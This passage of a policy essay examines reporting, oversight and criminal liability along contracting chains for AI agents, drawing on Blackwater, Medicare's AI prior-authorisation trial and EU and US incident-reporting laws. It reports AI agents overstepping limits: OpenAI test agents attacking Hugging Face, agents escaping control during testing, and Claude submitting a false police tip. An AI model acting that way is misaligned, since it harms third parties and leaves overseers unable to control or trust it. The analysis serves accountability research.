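- Virtix Health, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal. CMS threatened to withhold payment.

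Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the technical faults had not affected its clinical reviews.

CMS did far better here than the Army and Interior did at Abu Ghraib. It had deadlines to enforce and could withhold money. But most of these failures were easy to see from outside, because doctors complain when a letter doesn't arrive. It is much harder to tell whether a clinician read a patient's file before confirming a denial or just accepted the software's answer.

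The effect on patients is still unclear. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that about 1,000 pages of government records, which her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain, show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm. Sixteen hospitals in Washington state said in an April survey that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous". The letters from CMS do not establish that anyone lost treatment they needed.

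GAO examined CMS's launch document for WISeR in May and found that, in effect, it gives the companies the power to decide some claims. GAO was considering whether CMS should have sent the document to Congress first, and concluded that it should have. It did not consider whether the work was inherently governmental, but its description would still make it awkward for CMS to call the companies' work advice. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee has approved a ban on funding the programme, and Hanson notes that the next chance to enact one comes when the current spending law expires on December 11.

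### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis also depend on remote human assistants. In February 2026 the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of them work in the Philippines. He said that they give the cars guidance but do not drive them. Senator Ed Markey objected that the assistants' information could be out of date and that the arrangement created a security risk.

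Driverless cars can have a surprisingly large number of people supporting them. A New York Times investigation found that Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, had about 1.5 support workers per car (cited in Guillaud, 2026, *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*).

A Waymo car requests human help when its software registers uncertainty, so the software largely determines what the human sees. This is efficient, but the car won't request help if the software is wrong and registers no uncertainty. A benefits agent that refers only its doubtful cases to a person has the same weakness, because no reviewer will see the file if the agent misreads a document and registers no doubt.

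Requests for help can also arrive all at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked traffic across the city. The company later said that many of them had sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time, and that the backlog had delayed the responses. Staffing that is adequate on an ordinary day may therefore be too low when supervision matters most.

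If a contractor employs the assistants, the company that runs the cars also has to find out how long the assistants have for each answer, what they can see and whether their employer penalises them for being slow. If the contractor is abroad, a regulator may struggle to inspect the office or question the staff.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and the Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision.

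Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the other high-risk rules, both articles will apply to benefits decisions from December 2027.

In a European version of the invented case, the agency would be the deployer, but it could comply only if the prime contractor explained the agent's known weaknesses and supplied a working stop control. The prime contractor would in turn need the developer to tell it about changes to the model. If the subcontractor's employees watch the agent, the agency must make sure they have real authority to stop it, even when stopping it costs their employer money.

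Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), an article about private AI firms in military work, warns that "human-in-the-loop" language can hide the accountability problem. It recommends specifying who reviews the output, who can challenge it, who may override the system and how they record disagreements. It also argues that a company influences a decision when its software selects and ranks what the decision-maker sees. This happens when a benefits reviewer reads only the agent's summary of a file, because the summary will repeat whatever the agent misread.

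### How much two reviewers can check

If the benefits agent takes 3,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour shifts. Two reviewers could check 480 actions a day, or 16% of the total.

A random sample of 480 actions is enough to reveal a widespread fault. The agent wrongly stops an average of 400 payments a day, so the sample would include about 64 of them. If the errors are spread evenly through the day and the reviewers recognise them, there is a 99% chance that at least one will appear in the first 32 files, which two people can read in about half an hour.

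Sampling is much less useful for protecting individual claimants. Unless somebody halts the agent, the other 336 wrongful stops that day still take effect. Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. If only three of the day's 3,000 actions were wrong, the reviewers would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them.

The reviewers could instead concentrate on the most harmful actions. Suppose the agent also stops 80 payments a day correctly. During the fault it would make 480 stops a day, and the two reviewers could check every one. If no stop took effect until a person confirmed it, and the reviewers caught every mistake, nobody would wrongly lose a payment. Checking the 80 stops on a normal day would take one person less than three hours. A sixfold jump in stops should also set off an alarm before anyone opens a file.

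| Method | Actions checked per day | Wrongful stops seen per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, 12.5 shifts | 3,000 | 400 |
| Random sample, two reviewers | 480 | About 64 |
| Stops only, two reviewers | 480 | 400 |

Reviewing only the stops would miss payments that the agent wrongly approved, so the agency should also review a random sample of its other actions. Two minutes per file may also be too low an estimate. If checking the original documents takes ten minutes, two reviewers can check only 96 files a day, a fifth of the 480 stops. With the daily limit of 100 stops, which the agency could build into the agent's permissions, they could check nearly all of them.

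### When the reviewer takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the companies that built it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

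A low-paid reviewer at the subcontractor would be easy to blame. During the fault, each of the two reviewers would have to review 240 stops in a shift, with no time for a break. The log would show the reviewer's name beside every stop they approved, and all four organisations could point out that a human had approved it. But the prime contractor designed the screen, the subcontractor decided how many people to hire, and the agency may have chosen the cheapest bid.

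A reviewer who ignored a clear alert despite having enough time and the authority to stop the agent should be held responsible. An investigator can only determine whether this happened with evidence about the reviewer's working conditions. The contract should therefore require the subcontractor to record how many files each reviewer handled, how long they spent on each and how often they overruled the agent. A reviewer who almost never overrules the agent may be careless, or the agent may be very good. The agency can find out by adding files with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

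How the agency pays for the service matters as much as these records. If it pays for each file the subcontractor completes, every careful review reduces the subcontractor's profit, and a reviewer who halts the agent over a false alarm can cost the subcontractor a day's income. The agency could pay for reviewers' time separately and keep paying while the agent is off, so that reviewers don't risk their jobs by stopping it.

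## Reporting incidents up the chain

A reviewer who halts the benefits agent keeps it from wrongly stopping more payments, but the agency still doesn't know that some claimants can't pay their rent. For the agency to find out, someone must notice that something is wrong, recognise it as an incident and tell the next firm in the chain. The report then has to reach an authority with the power to act, and that authority has to follow it up. At nearly every step, whoever knows most about the incident has a reason not to report it.

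| Step | Who is likely to know in the invented case | Why they might not act |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The subcontractor's reviewers; claimants whose money is missing | Reviewers are busy, and claimants may think the mistake is theirs |
| Recognising an incident | The subcontractor's managers | Calling it an incident starts deadlines and may cost them the contract |
| Telling the next firm | The subcontractor, then the prime contractor | The report is evidence that the sender broke its own contract |
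| Reaching an authority | The prime contractor, the developer or the agency | Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Following up | The agency or a regulator | The agency needs the service to keep running |

Recognising an incident is the easiest step to delay, because it depends on judgement. A manager who sees 480 stops in a day instead of the usual 80 can decide that it was a busy day, and no deadline applies until someone recognises the incident.

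The claimants have the least reason to stay silent, but each sees only one missing payment. The agency can see the pattern if it counts their complaints. If one in twenty of the first day's 400 claimants phoned, the agency would have 20 similar calls, perhaps before any contractor had admitted anything.

### What happened to Blackwater's reports

Private security companies in Iraq reported many of their shootings. The process failed mainly at the last step, when the client did little with the reports.

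On October 1, 2007, two weeks after the Nisour Square shooting, the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform released a memorandum on Blackwater, which guarded American diplomats for the State Department. The staff used the company's own reports to count 195 incidents since the start of 2005 in which Blackwater guards fired their weapons, about 1.4 a week. The guards fired first in 163 of them (84%), although the contract allowed only defensive force.

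Firing first is not always an abuse where car bombs are common. Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, told the committee that his guards had fired on only 56 of their 1,873 escort missions so far in 2007, or about 3%. But when guards fired first in 84% of shootings, the State Department should at least have asked questions. The staff found no evidence in the documents that it had. After a death, the department usually asked the company to pay the family.

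The reports were also poor evidence of harm. The guards generally fired from moving vehicles and drove on without checking whether they had hit anyone, so the reports' count of 16 Iraqi casualties is probably too low. Some guards also lied. According to a State Department document that the memorandum cites, they tried to cover up a fatal shooting in 2005.

An incident report that goes to only one client does not warn the next one. On Christmas Eve 2006, a Blackwater employee who had been drinking shot and killed a guard of Iraq's vice-president. The State Department knew almost immediately and let him leave the country within 36 hours. Blackwater dismissed him, but about two months later he was working for another military contractor in Kuwait.

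In December 2007 the State and Defense departments agreed on common rules for reporting serious incidents. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, who audited American spending there, found in April 2009 that reporting had improved. But the offices collecting the reports kept separate databases that didn't match, and they didn't all define a serious incident the same way. The auditors therefore could not be sure that the government had recorded every incident, let alone investigated it.

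### Reporting duties for armed guards

The regulations that Congress had ordered for armed contractors, 32 CFR Part 159, took effect in 2009 and reached their final form in 2011. They require a report whenever:

- a guard fires a weapon;
- a guard dies or suffers an injury on duty;
- a guard's conduct kills or injures somebody;
- a guard's conduct destroys property;
- guards come under attack;
- guards use non-lethal measures against a perceived threat, in an incident that could significantly affect American objectives.

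A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.225-7039, imposes the same list on the company. The company must copy the clause into its security subcontracts and give government investigators access to its staff and information.

The list works well because most of the triggers are physical events. A guard who fires a rifle has to report it even if the shot was justified and hit nobody, so reporting it does not imply wrongdoing, and a manager cannot easily argue that nothing happened.

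The rules still depend on the company to send the report, and they leave the detailed procedure to the regional military commander. Armed guards also have to know the rules, but Commander Ruhullah, the Afghan convoy guard, said he had never heard of them.

### Four sets of rules for AI

The main reporting rules for AI are in European law and US state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with incident-reporting laws for the most advanced models. The table covers the two older state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), Article 73 of the EU AI Act, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models.

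| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most capable models, if they signed | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Main triggers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Much the same as SB 53 |
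| Longest deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when | The provider or deployer becomes aware | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns of the incident |
| Integrator covered? | Yes, if it is the provider | No | No | No |
| Operator covered? | Only if it counts as the deployer | No | No | No |
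| Applies from | December 2027 for benefits decisions | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 shortens the deadline to 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, so missing information is no reason for delay. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities, so the authorities do not rely entirely on the provider to report honestly.

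The code of practice covers developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. They report to the European Commission's AI Office, within two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, developers should also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports, and tell downstream firms and users how to report to them. This is useful in a long chain, where a developer may otherwise never hear what its model did. But the code doesn't require downstream firms to report incidents to the developer.

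SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its models, so a company that only builds on someone else's model doesn't count. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public, which would include an integrator or a subcontractor's reviewer, can also send reports. The office must review the developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

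The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. Secrecy makes it easier for developers to be candid and protects details an attacker could use. But a client that reads only the summary can't tell whether the incidents involved the model it has bought.

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but its value depends on when the clock starts. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, it started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreed law that December, she described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, a company that would prefer not to know about an incident could delay its report by taking longer to determine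 that one had occurred.

A firm that doesn't monitor its agents can truthfully say that it has discovered nothing, so a reporting deadline that runs from when the firm "discovers" or "becomes aware of" an incident may never start.

None of the American rules would cover the 1,200 stopped payments. SB 53's triggers mostly require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and its threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, while the payments withheld came to $1.08 million. Article 73 might apply to a similar case in Europe if the agent's mistakes broke a law protecting fundamental rights, for instance by affecting mainly claimants of one nationality. A misreading of documents that affected everyone alike would be harder to bring under Article 73.

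The reviewer at the subcontractor has somewhat better protection than one would expect from the reporting laws. A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, bars contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who report gross mismanagement of a federal contract to certain officials, including those who oversee the contract. But the reviewer still has to know who those officials are, and a subcontractor has little reason to tell employees how to contact them.

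### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face was not involved in the test, and for several days it did not know who had attacked it.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
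|---|---|
| July 9 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly without knowing who was responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
| August 10 | A California official tells a hearing that SB 53 did not require a report |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues |

The dates of the attack come from Fortune (2026). California measures the attack itself at about two and a half days.

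KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company reported the attack to law enforcement and changed its alarms so that a serious alert would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

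It is less clear when OpenAI knew. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd on their own network but did not realise that the agents had attacked another company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed the intrusion to Hugging Face about ten days after it happened.

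The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. If that is right, the failure began when OpenAI did not recognize those signs, and a shorter legal deadline would not have helped.

In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. For example, nobody had died or been injured, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

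The closest fit is an incident in which a model uses deception against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. The European code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, although it is less clear how the code treats a model that its developer has never released.

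In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that stops benefit payments using access that the agency gave it.

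### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and take away any profits from the alleged violations. The attorney general says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and then obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

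The complaint alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. This would be concealment only if OpenAI had promised or owed the public a full list. Many of the undisclosed incidents may also have been minor. OpenAI wrote in July that it had found no other activity as severe or as extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the other incidents were without descriptions of them, which the attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide.

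OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said that the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

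OpenAI named itself publicly even though the state thought no reporting law required it to. If the company ends up much worse off than if it had stayed silent, other developers will notice. That is a reason to reduce penalties somewhat for firms that report early and fully, but not to drop the case, because the state also alleges deception.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, though it had none. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

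Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that the cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic published its own report two days after notifying them. It also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

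The harm was small because the tip had ended up marked as spam. As a reporting failure, though, it was in one respect worse than the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, while the police had only an ordinary web form and no reason to suspect that software had written it. Only Anthropic had the evidence, and for more than two months either nobody there had found it or nobody had passed it on.

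No American reporting law would have required Anthropic to tell the police. Such a law is hard to write, because one that covered every mistaken web form would send regulators more reports than they could handle. A duty to tell the recipient is much easier to justify, since a short message to the police in July would have taken Anthropic almost no effort.

### What a longer chain would add

Both incidents began in a developer's own work. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models and were running the agents themselves, so they could examine the records without asking a supplier for logs and disclose what they found without asking a customer for permission.

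Suppose instead that the benefits subcontractor's agent had sent the false tip. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer would have no transcript to search. The subcontractor would have one, but it might lose its client if it reported the incident. If the police somehow recognised the tip as false and automated, they might trace it to a cloud computing company and from there to the subcontractor. Each company might ask for a court order before naming its customer.

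Even one outside partner can cause confusion. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said the tests were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner had built the tests in all four incidents Anthropic eventually found, and that Anthropic notified everyone affected. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but if the partner had held them instead, Anthropic would have had to rely on the partner to look for evidence of what might have been the partner's own mistake.

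### The clocks in the invented case

If the subcontractor recognises the fault as soon as it starts and each firm has 72 hours to send a notice, as in the GSA clause, the agency may not learn of the fault until the end of day six. The subcontractor could take its full 72 hours to tell the prime contractor, which could then take another 72 hours to tell the agency. The fault lasted three days, so the agency would hear about it three days after the last wrongful stop. If the subcontractor had to notify the agency and the prime contractor at the same time, the agency would learn by the end of day three.

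The next table shows how many wrongful stops would occur under each arrangement if the agent made 400 a day and nobody halted it until the agency heard about the problem.

| Arrangement | Agency learns after | Payments wrongly stopped by then |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm takes 72 hours in turn | 6 days | 2,400 |
| Subcontractor notifies both within 72 hours | 3 days | 1,200 |
| Each firm takes 24 hours in turn | 2 days | 800 |
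| Subcontractor notifies both within 24 hours | 1 day | 400 |
| Automatic notice at 160 stops in a day | 8 hours | About 133 |

Notifying both parties at once halves the delay to three days, but that is still too long for software that makes a mistake every few minutes. The last arrangement follows the same reasoning as the rules for armed guards. The contract could require a report whenever the agent makes 160 stops in a day, twice the normal number, whatever the cause. During the fault the agent makes 20 stops an hour if it works around the clock, so it would reach 160 after eight hours. The payment system could send the report automatically, so nobody at the subcontractor would have to decide whether to admit a mistake.

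When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an alert appears at nine on Monday morning, and the subcontractor's managers do not agree until nine on Friday that it was an incident. If the 72 hours run from their decision, the subcontractor can wait until the following Monday to notify the prime contractor, which then has until Thursday to tell the agency. Every firm has met its deadline, but the agency learns of the incident ten days after the alert. The contract should count the time from the alert, or from when any firm in the chain had good reason to suspect a fault.

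A European regulator would wait even longer. If the prime contractor is the provider and learns of the incident from the subcontractor on day three, its 15-day reporting deadline under Article 73 could fall on day 18. The 15 days would start when the subcontractor learns of the incident only if the law treats the subcontractor as a deployer, which is uncertain. The prime contractor therefore has a small incentive to delay hearing from its subcontractor.

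Prime contractors have reasonable objections to parallel notice. A subcontractor may raise a false alarm or blame the prime contractor's instructions before anyone has checked, and the agency could receive two conflicting accounts. These problems come mostly from asking for an explanation too early. The contract can instead require a notice within hours, limited to what the agent did, how many payments it affected and whether it is still running. The firms can then have a few weeks to investigate the cause. If the subcontractor turns out to be at fault, the agency can treat prompt notice as a reason for leniency.

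That notice should also include a list of the affected claimants. Article 73 and the American laws require reports to governments but do not require anyone to tell the people harmed. With the list, the agency could restore the payments and write to the claimants before it knew which firm had caused the fault.

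## Criminal investigation and jurisdiction

Once the agency has restored the payments, prosecutors may ask whether anyone in the contracting chain committed a crime. To bring a case, they need a law that covers the conduct, a court with power over the suspect, and evidence the court will accept. American prosecutors had trouble with all three when they pursued security contractors who shot civilians in Iraq. They eventually won convictions, but a president later pardoned the guards.

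### Why guards in Iraq could fall between legal systems

A country normally prosecutes crimes committed on its territory, but Iraq could not prosecute most foreign contractors. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led body that governed Iraq after the invasion, issued its revised Order 17 the day before it handed over power. The order made foreign contractors immune from arrest and trial in Iraq for anything they did under the terms of their contracts.

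On paper, the immunity covered only acts performed under the contract, which would hardly include murder, and the government that had sent the contractor could waive the immunity in writing. But if that government certified that the contractor had acted under the contract, an Iraqi court had to treat the certificate as conclusive. After the Nisour Square shootings, the Iraqi cabinet moved to cancel the immunity in October 2007, according to Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Revokes U.S.-Imposed Contractor Immunity* (2007).

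Order 17 left American courts free to try contractors, but most American criminal law doesn't apply abroad. The military used to court-martial civilians who accompanied it overseas, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 and 1960 that this violated their constitutional rights. Congress did not begin to fill the gap until 2000, when the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) let federal courts try the Defense Department's civilian employees and contractors for serious crimes committed abroad.

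At first, MEJA did not cover contractors for agencies other than the Defense Department, such as the interrogators at Abu Ghraib, whom the Army had hired through the Interior Department. In 2004 Congress extended it to contractors for any federal agency, and to subcontractors at any tier, but only to the extent that their employment "relates to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas". Blackwater's guards protected diplomats for the State Department, so it was unclear whether MEJA covered them. MEJA also excludes citizens and residents of the country where the crime takes place, so it did not apply to the Afghans who made up most of the Pentagon's armed guards in Afghanistan.

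In 2006 Congress tried military law again, extending it from civilians accompanying troops in the field "in time of war" to those doing so in any "contingency operation", which included Iraq (Doyle, 2012, *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act*). The old Supreme Court rulings still made it risky to court-martial an American civilian. The first civilian the Army tried under the new wording, in 2008, was an interpreter with Canadian and Iraqi citizenship. It was also doubtful that a diplomat's bodyguard counted as accompanying an armed force.

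The simplest solution was to extend MEJA to every agency's contractors, whatever mission they supported. Eighteen days after the Nisour Square shootings, the House passed a bill that did this for contractors working in or near a military operation. The White House objected that "proximity" to an operation was too vague a test for a criminal law and that the bill could disrupt national security work. The Senate never acted on the bill.

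Later versions, called the Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, also failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved one in June 2011 (Human Rights First, 2011), and Senator Patrick Leahy introduced another in 2014. Causes' *Prosecuting Overseas Crimes Committed by U.S. Contractors (S. 1377)* attributes the repeated failures to a dispute over whether to shield intelligence officers, who may have to break foreign laws to do their jobs. Congress could have addressed this reasonable concern by exempting intelligence work while still covering armed guards.

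### The Nisour Square case from 2007 to 2020

On September 16, 2007, a car bomb exploded near an American diplomat under Blackwater's protection. A support convoy of four armoured vehicles had orders to meet the diplomat's team at a checkpoint. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slatten* (2017), the convoy's leader ignored the orders and drove to Nisour Square, where the guards stopped all traffic.

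A few minutes later, one guard shot the driver of a white Kia in the forehead. A Blackwater analyst had warned days earlier that bombers might use that type of car. Iraqi police officers waved at the guards to stop shooting, but the guards fired heavily into the Kia, hit it with grenades, and then shot people who were running for cover. One guard radioed that the convoy was under fire, though others could not find an attacker.

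Iraq's government counted 17 dead. The American case concerned 14 people killed and 17 wounded, and it took 13 years to run its course.

| Stage | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State Department interviews, September 2007 | Guards had to give statements | Department policy, which later damaged the evidence |
| First prosecution, dismissed December 2009 | Judge threw out all the charges | Evidence, because the case relied on those statements |
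| Appeal, 2011 | Case revived | Law on how to deal with tainted evidence |
| Trial, 2014 | Jury convicted four guards | Evidence |
| Appeal, 2017 | Court upheld jurisdiction, but ordered one new trial and three new sentences | Law |
| Retrials and new sentences, 2018 to 2019 | Murder conviction again for one guard; shorter sentences for three | Evidence for the verdict, law for the sentences |
| Pardons, December 2020 | All four went free | Politics |

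The first prosecution failed because the State Department, in its investigation, had required every guard in the convoy to give an account of the shootings. The US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, so when the government forces someone to talk, prosecutors may not use the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against that person. Some of the grand jury's witnesses had relied on the guards' statements, so the judge dismissed the case against all the defendants.

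The appeals court agreed in 2011 that the statements were compelled, but told the judge to assess separately how they had affected the case against each defendant. The Justice Department then started again with new prosecutors and a new grand jury. By then, the deadline for charging one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter had passed. Prosecutors instead charged him with first-degree murder, which has no deadline. In 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of murder. It convicted three others, Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard, of manslaughter and firearms offences. Slatten received a life sentence, and the others received 30 years and a day each.

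On appeal, the guards argued that MEJA did not cover them because protecting diplomats was the State Department's job. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, finding that by 2007 the Defense Department's mission in Iraq included rebuilding the country's government and economy, and that the diplomats were part of that effort. Blackwater had also taken over escort work from soldiers, freeing them for other duties. Under the court's reading, the guards' jobs, rather than the shooting itself, had to relate to the military's mission. The court left open whether MEJA would cover, for example, a State Department food contractor's employee who assaulted someone. The guards called the court's reading "virtually boundless" in their petition to the Supreme Court, but the convictions stood.

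The ruling also gave Slatten a new trial, because the first jury had not heard a co-defendant's statements that he, not Slatten, had fired the first shots. The judges found 30-year sentences unconstitutionally harsh for the other three defendants. The jury deadlocked in Slatten's first retrial. At the next retrial, a jury convicted him of murder in December 2018, and he again received a life sentence. In 2019 Judge Royce Lamberth resentenced the others to between about 12 and a half and 15 years. According to the Justice Department, he said the sentences reflected American values: "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions."

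On December 22, 2020, President Donald Trump pardoned all four. The pardons did not resolve any questions about the evidence or MEJA, so a future prosecutor can still rely on the 2017 ruling. But that ruling took ten years to obtain and covers only contractors whose work is linked to the military. Prosecutors never charged Blackwater itself over the shootings.

### Which of these problems AI agents share

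Geography is less of an obstacle in the invented case. Even if the subcontractor's staff work abroad, the payments and the claimants are in the United States, and American courts can often try crimes that have their effects there. MEJA covers conduct outside the United States, so it would fit poorly if someone in the United States caused harm abroad. For example, an engineer in Virginia might recklessly configure an agent that causes a death in Baghdad. Iraq could try to prosecute the engineer, unless it had granted an immunity like Order 17, but it would first need custody of the engineer.

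The problem of compelled statements could easily recur. After 1,200 wrongful stops, a federal agency would want explanations quickly. If it told the subcontractor's reviewers to answer questions or lose their jobs, prosecutors might be unable to use their answers, or any evidence derived from them, against those reviewers. The agency should consult criminal investigators before it orders anyone to talk.

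Logs help here because a record the software made before anyone asked for it is not a compelled statement. American companies also have no constitutional right to withhold documents on the ground that they are incriminating. The agency can collect the logs and restore payments without a reviewer's confession.

### Proving what a person or company knew

Because no court can try an AI agent, prosecutors have to find a guilty person or company, and for most serious crimes they must prove the accused's state of mind. Intent is the hardest to prove. Recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it, is somewhat easier. Criminal negligence covers people who did not notice such a risk, if they took far less care than a reasonable person would.

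The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows how much depends on the mental state a law requires. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Nothing indicates that OpenAI told its agents to enter another company's network. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

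Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The hacking law offers limited help because its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without permission. A company that carelessly let an agent escape would therefore have a good defence.

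Federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company once an employee is guilty. Under a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909, a company is responsible for a crime an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But software is not an employee, so if every human at the company lacked the necessary state of mind, prosecutors have no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

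Prosecutors sometimes try to prove what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved an instruction that let the jury add up its employees' knowledge. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected this approach in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, objecting to inferring a guilty state of mind from pieces of innocent knowledge. Even the Bank of New England approach combines knowledge only within one company, and the contracting chains behind AI agents usually involve several.

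Suppose the developer knew that its model often misread a certain form, the prime contractor knew that the agent would receive thousands of these forms, and a reviewer at the subcontractor noticed that the number of stops had jumped. Each could honestly claim not to have known of a substantial risk, even though together they knew enough to prevent most of the damage.

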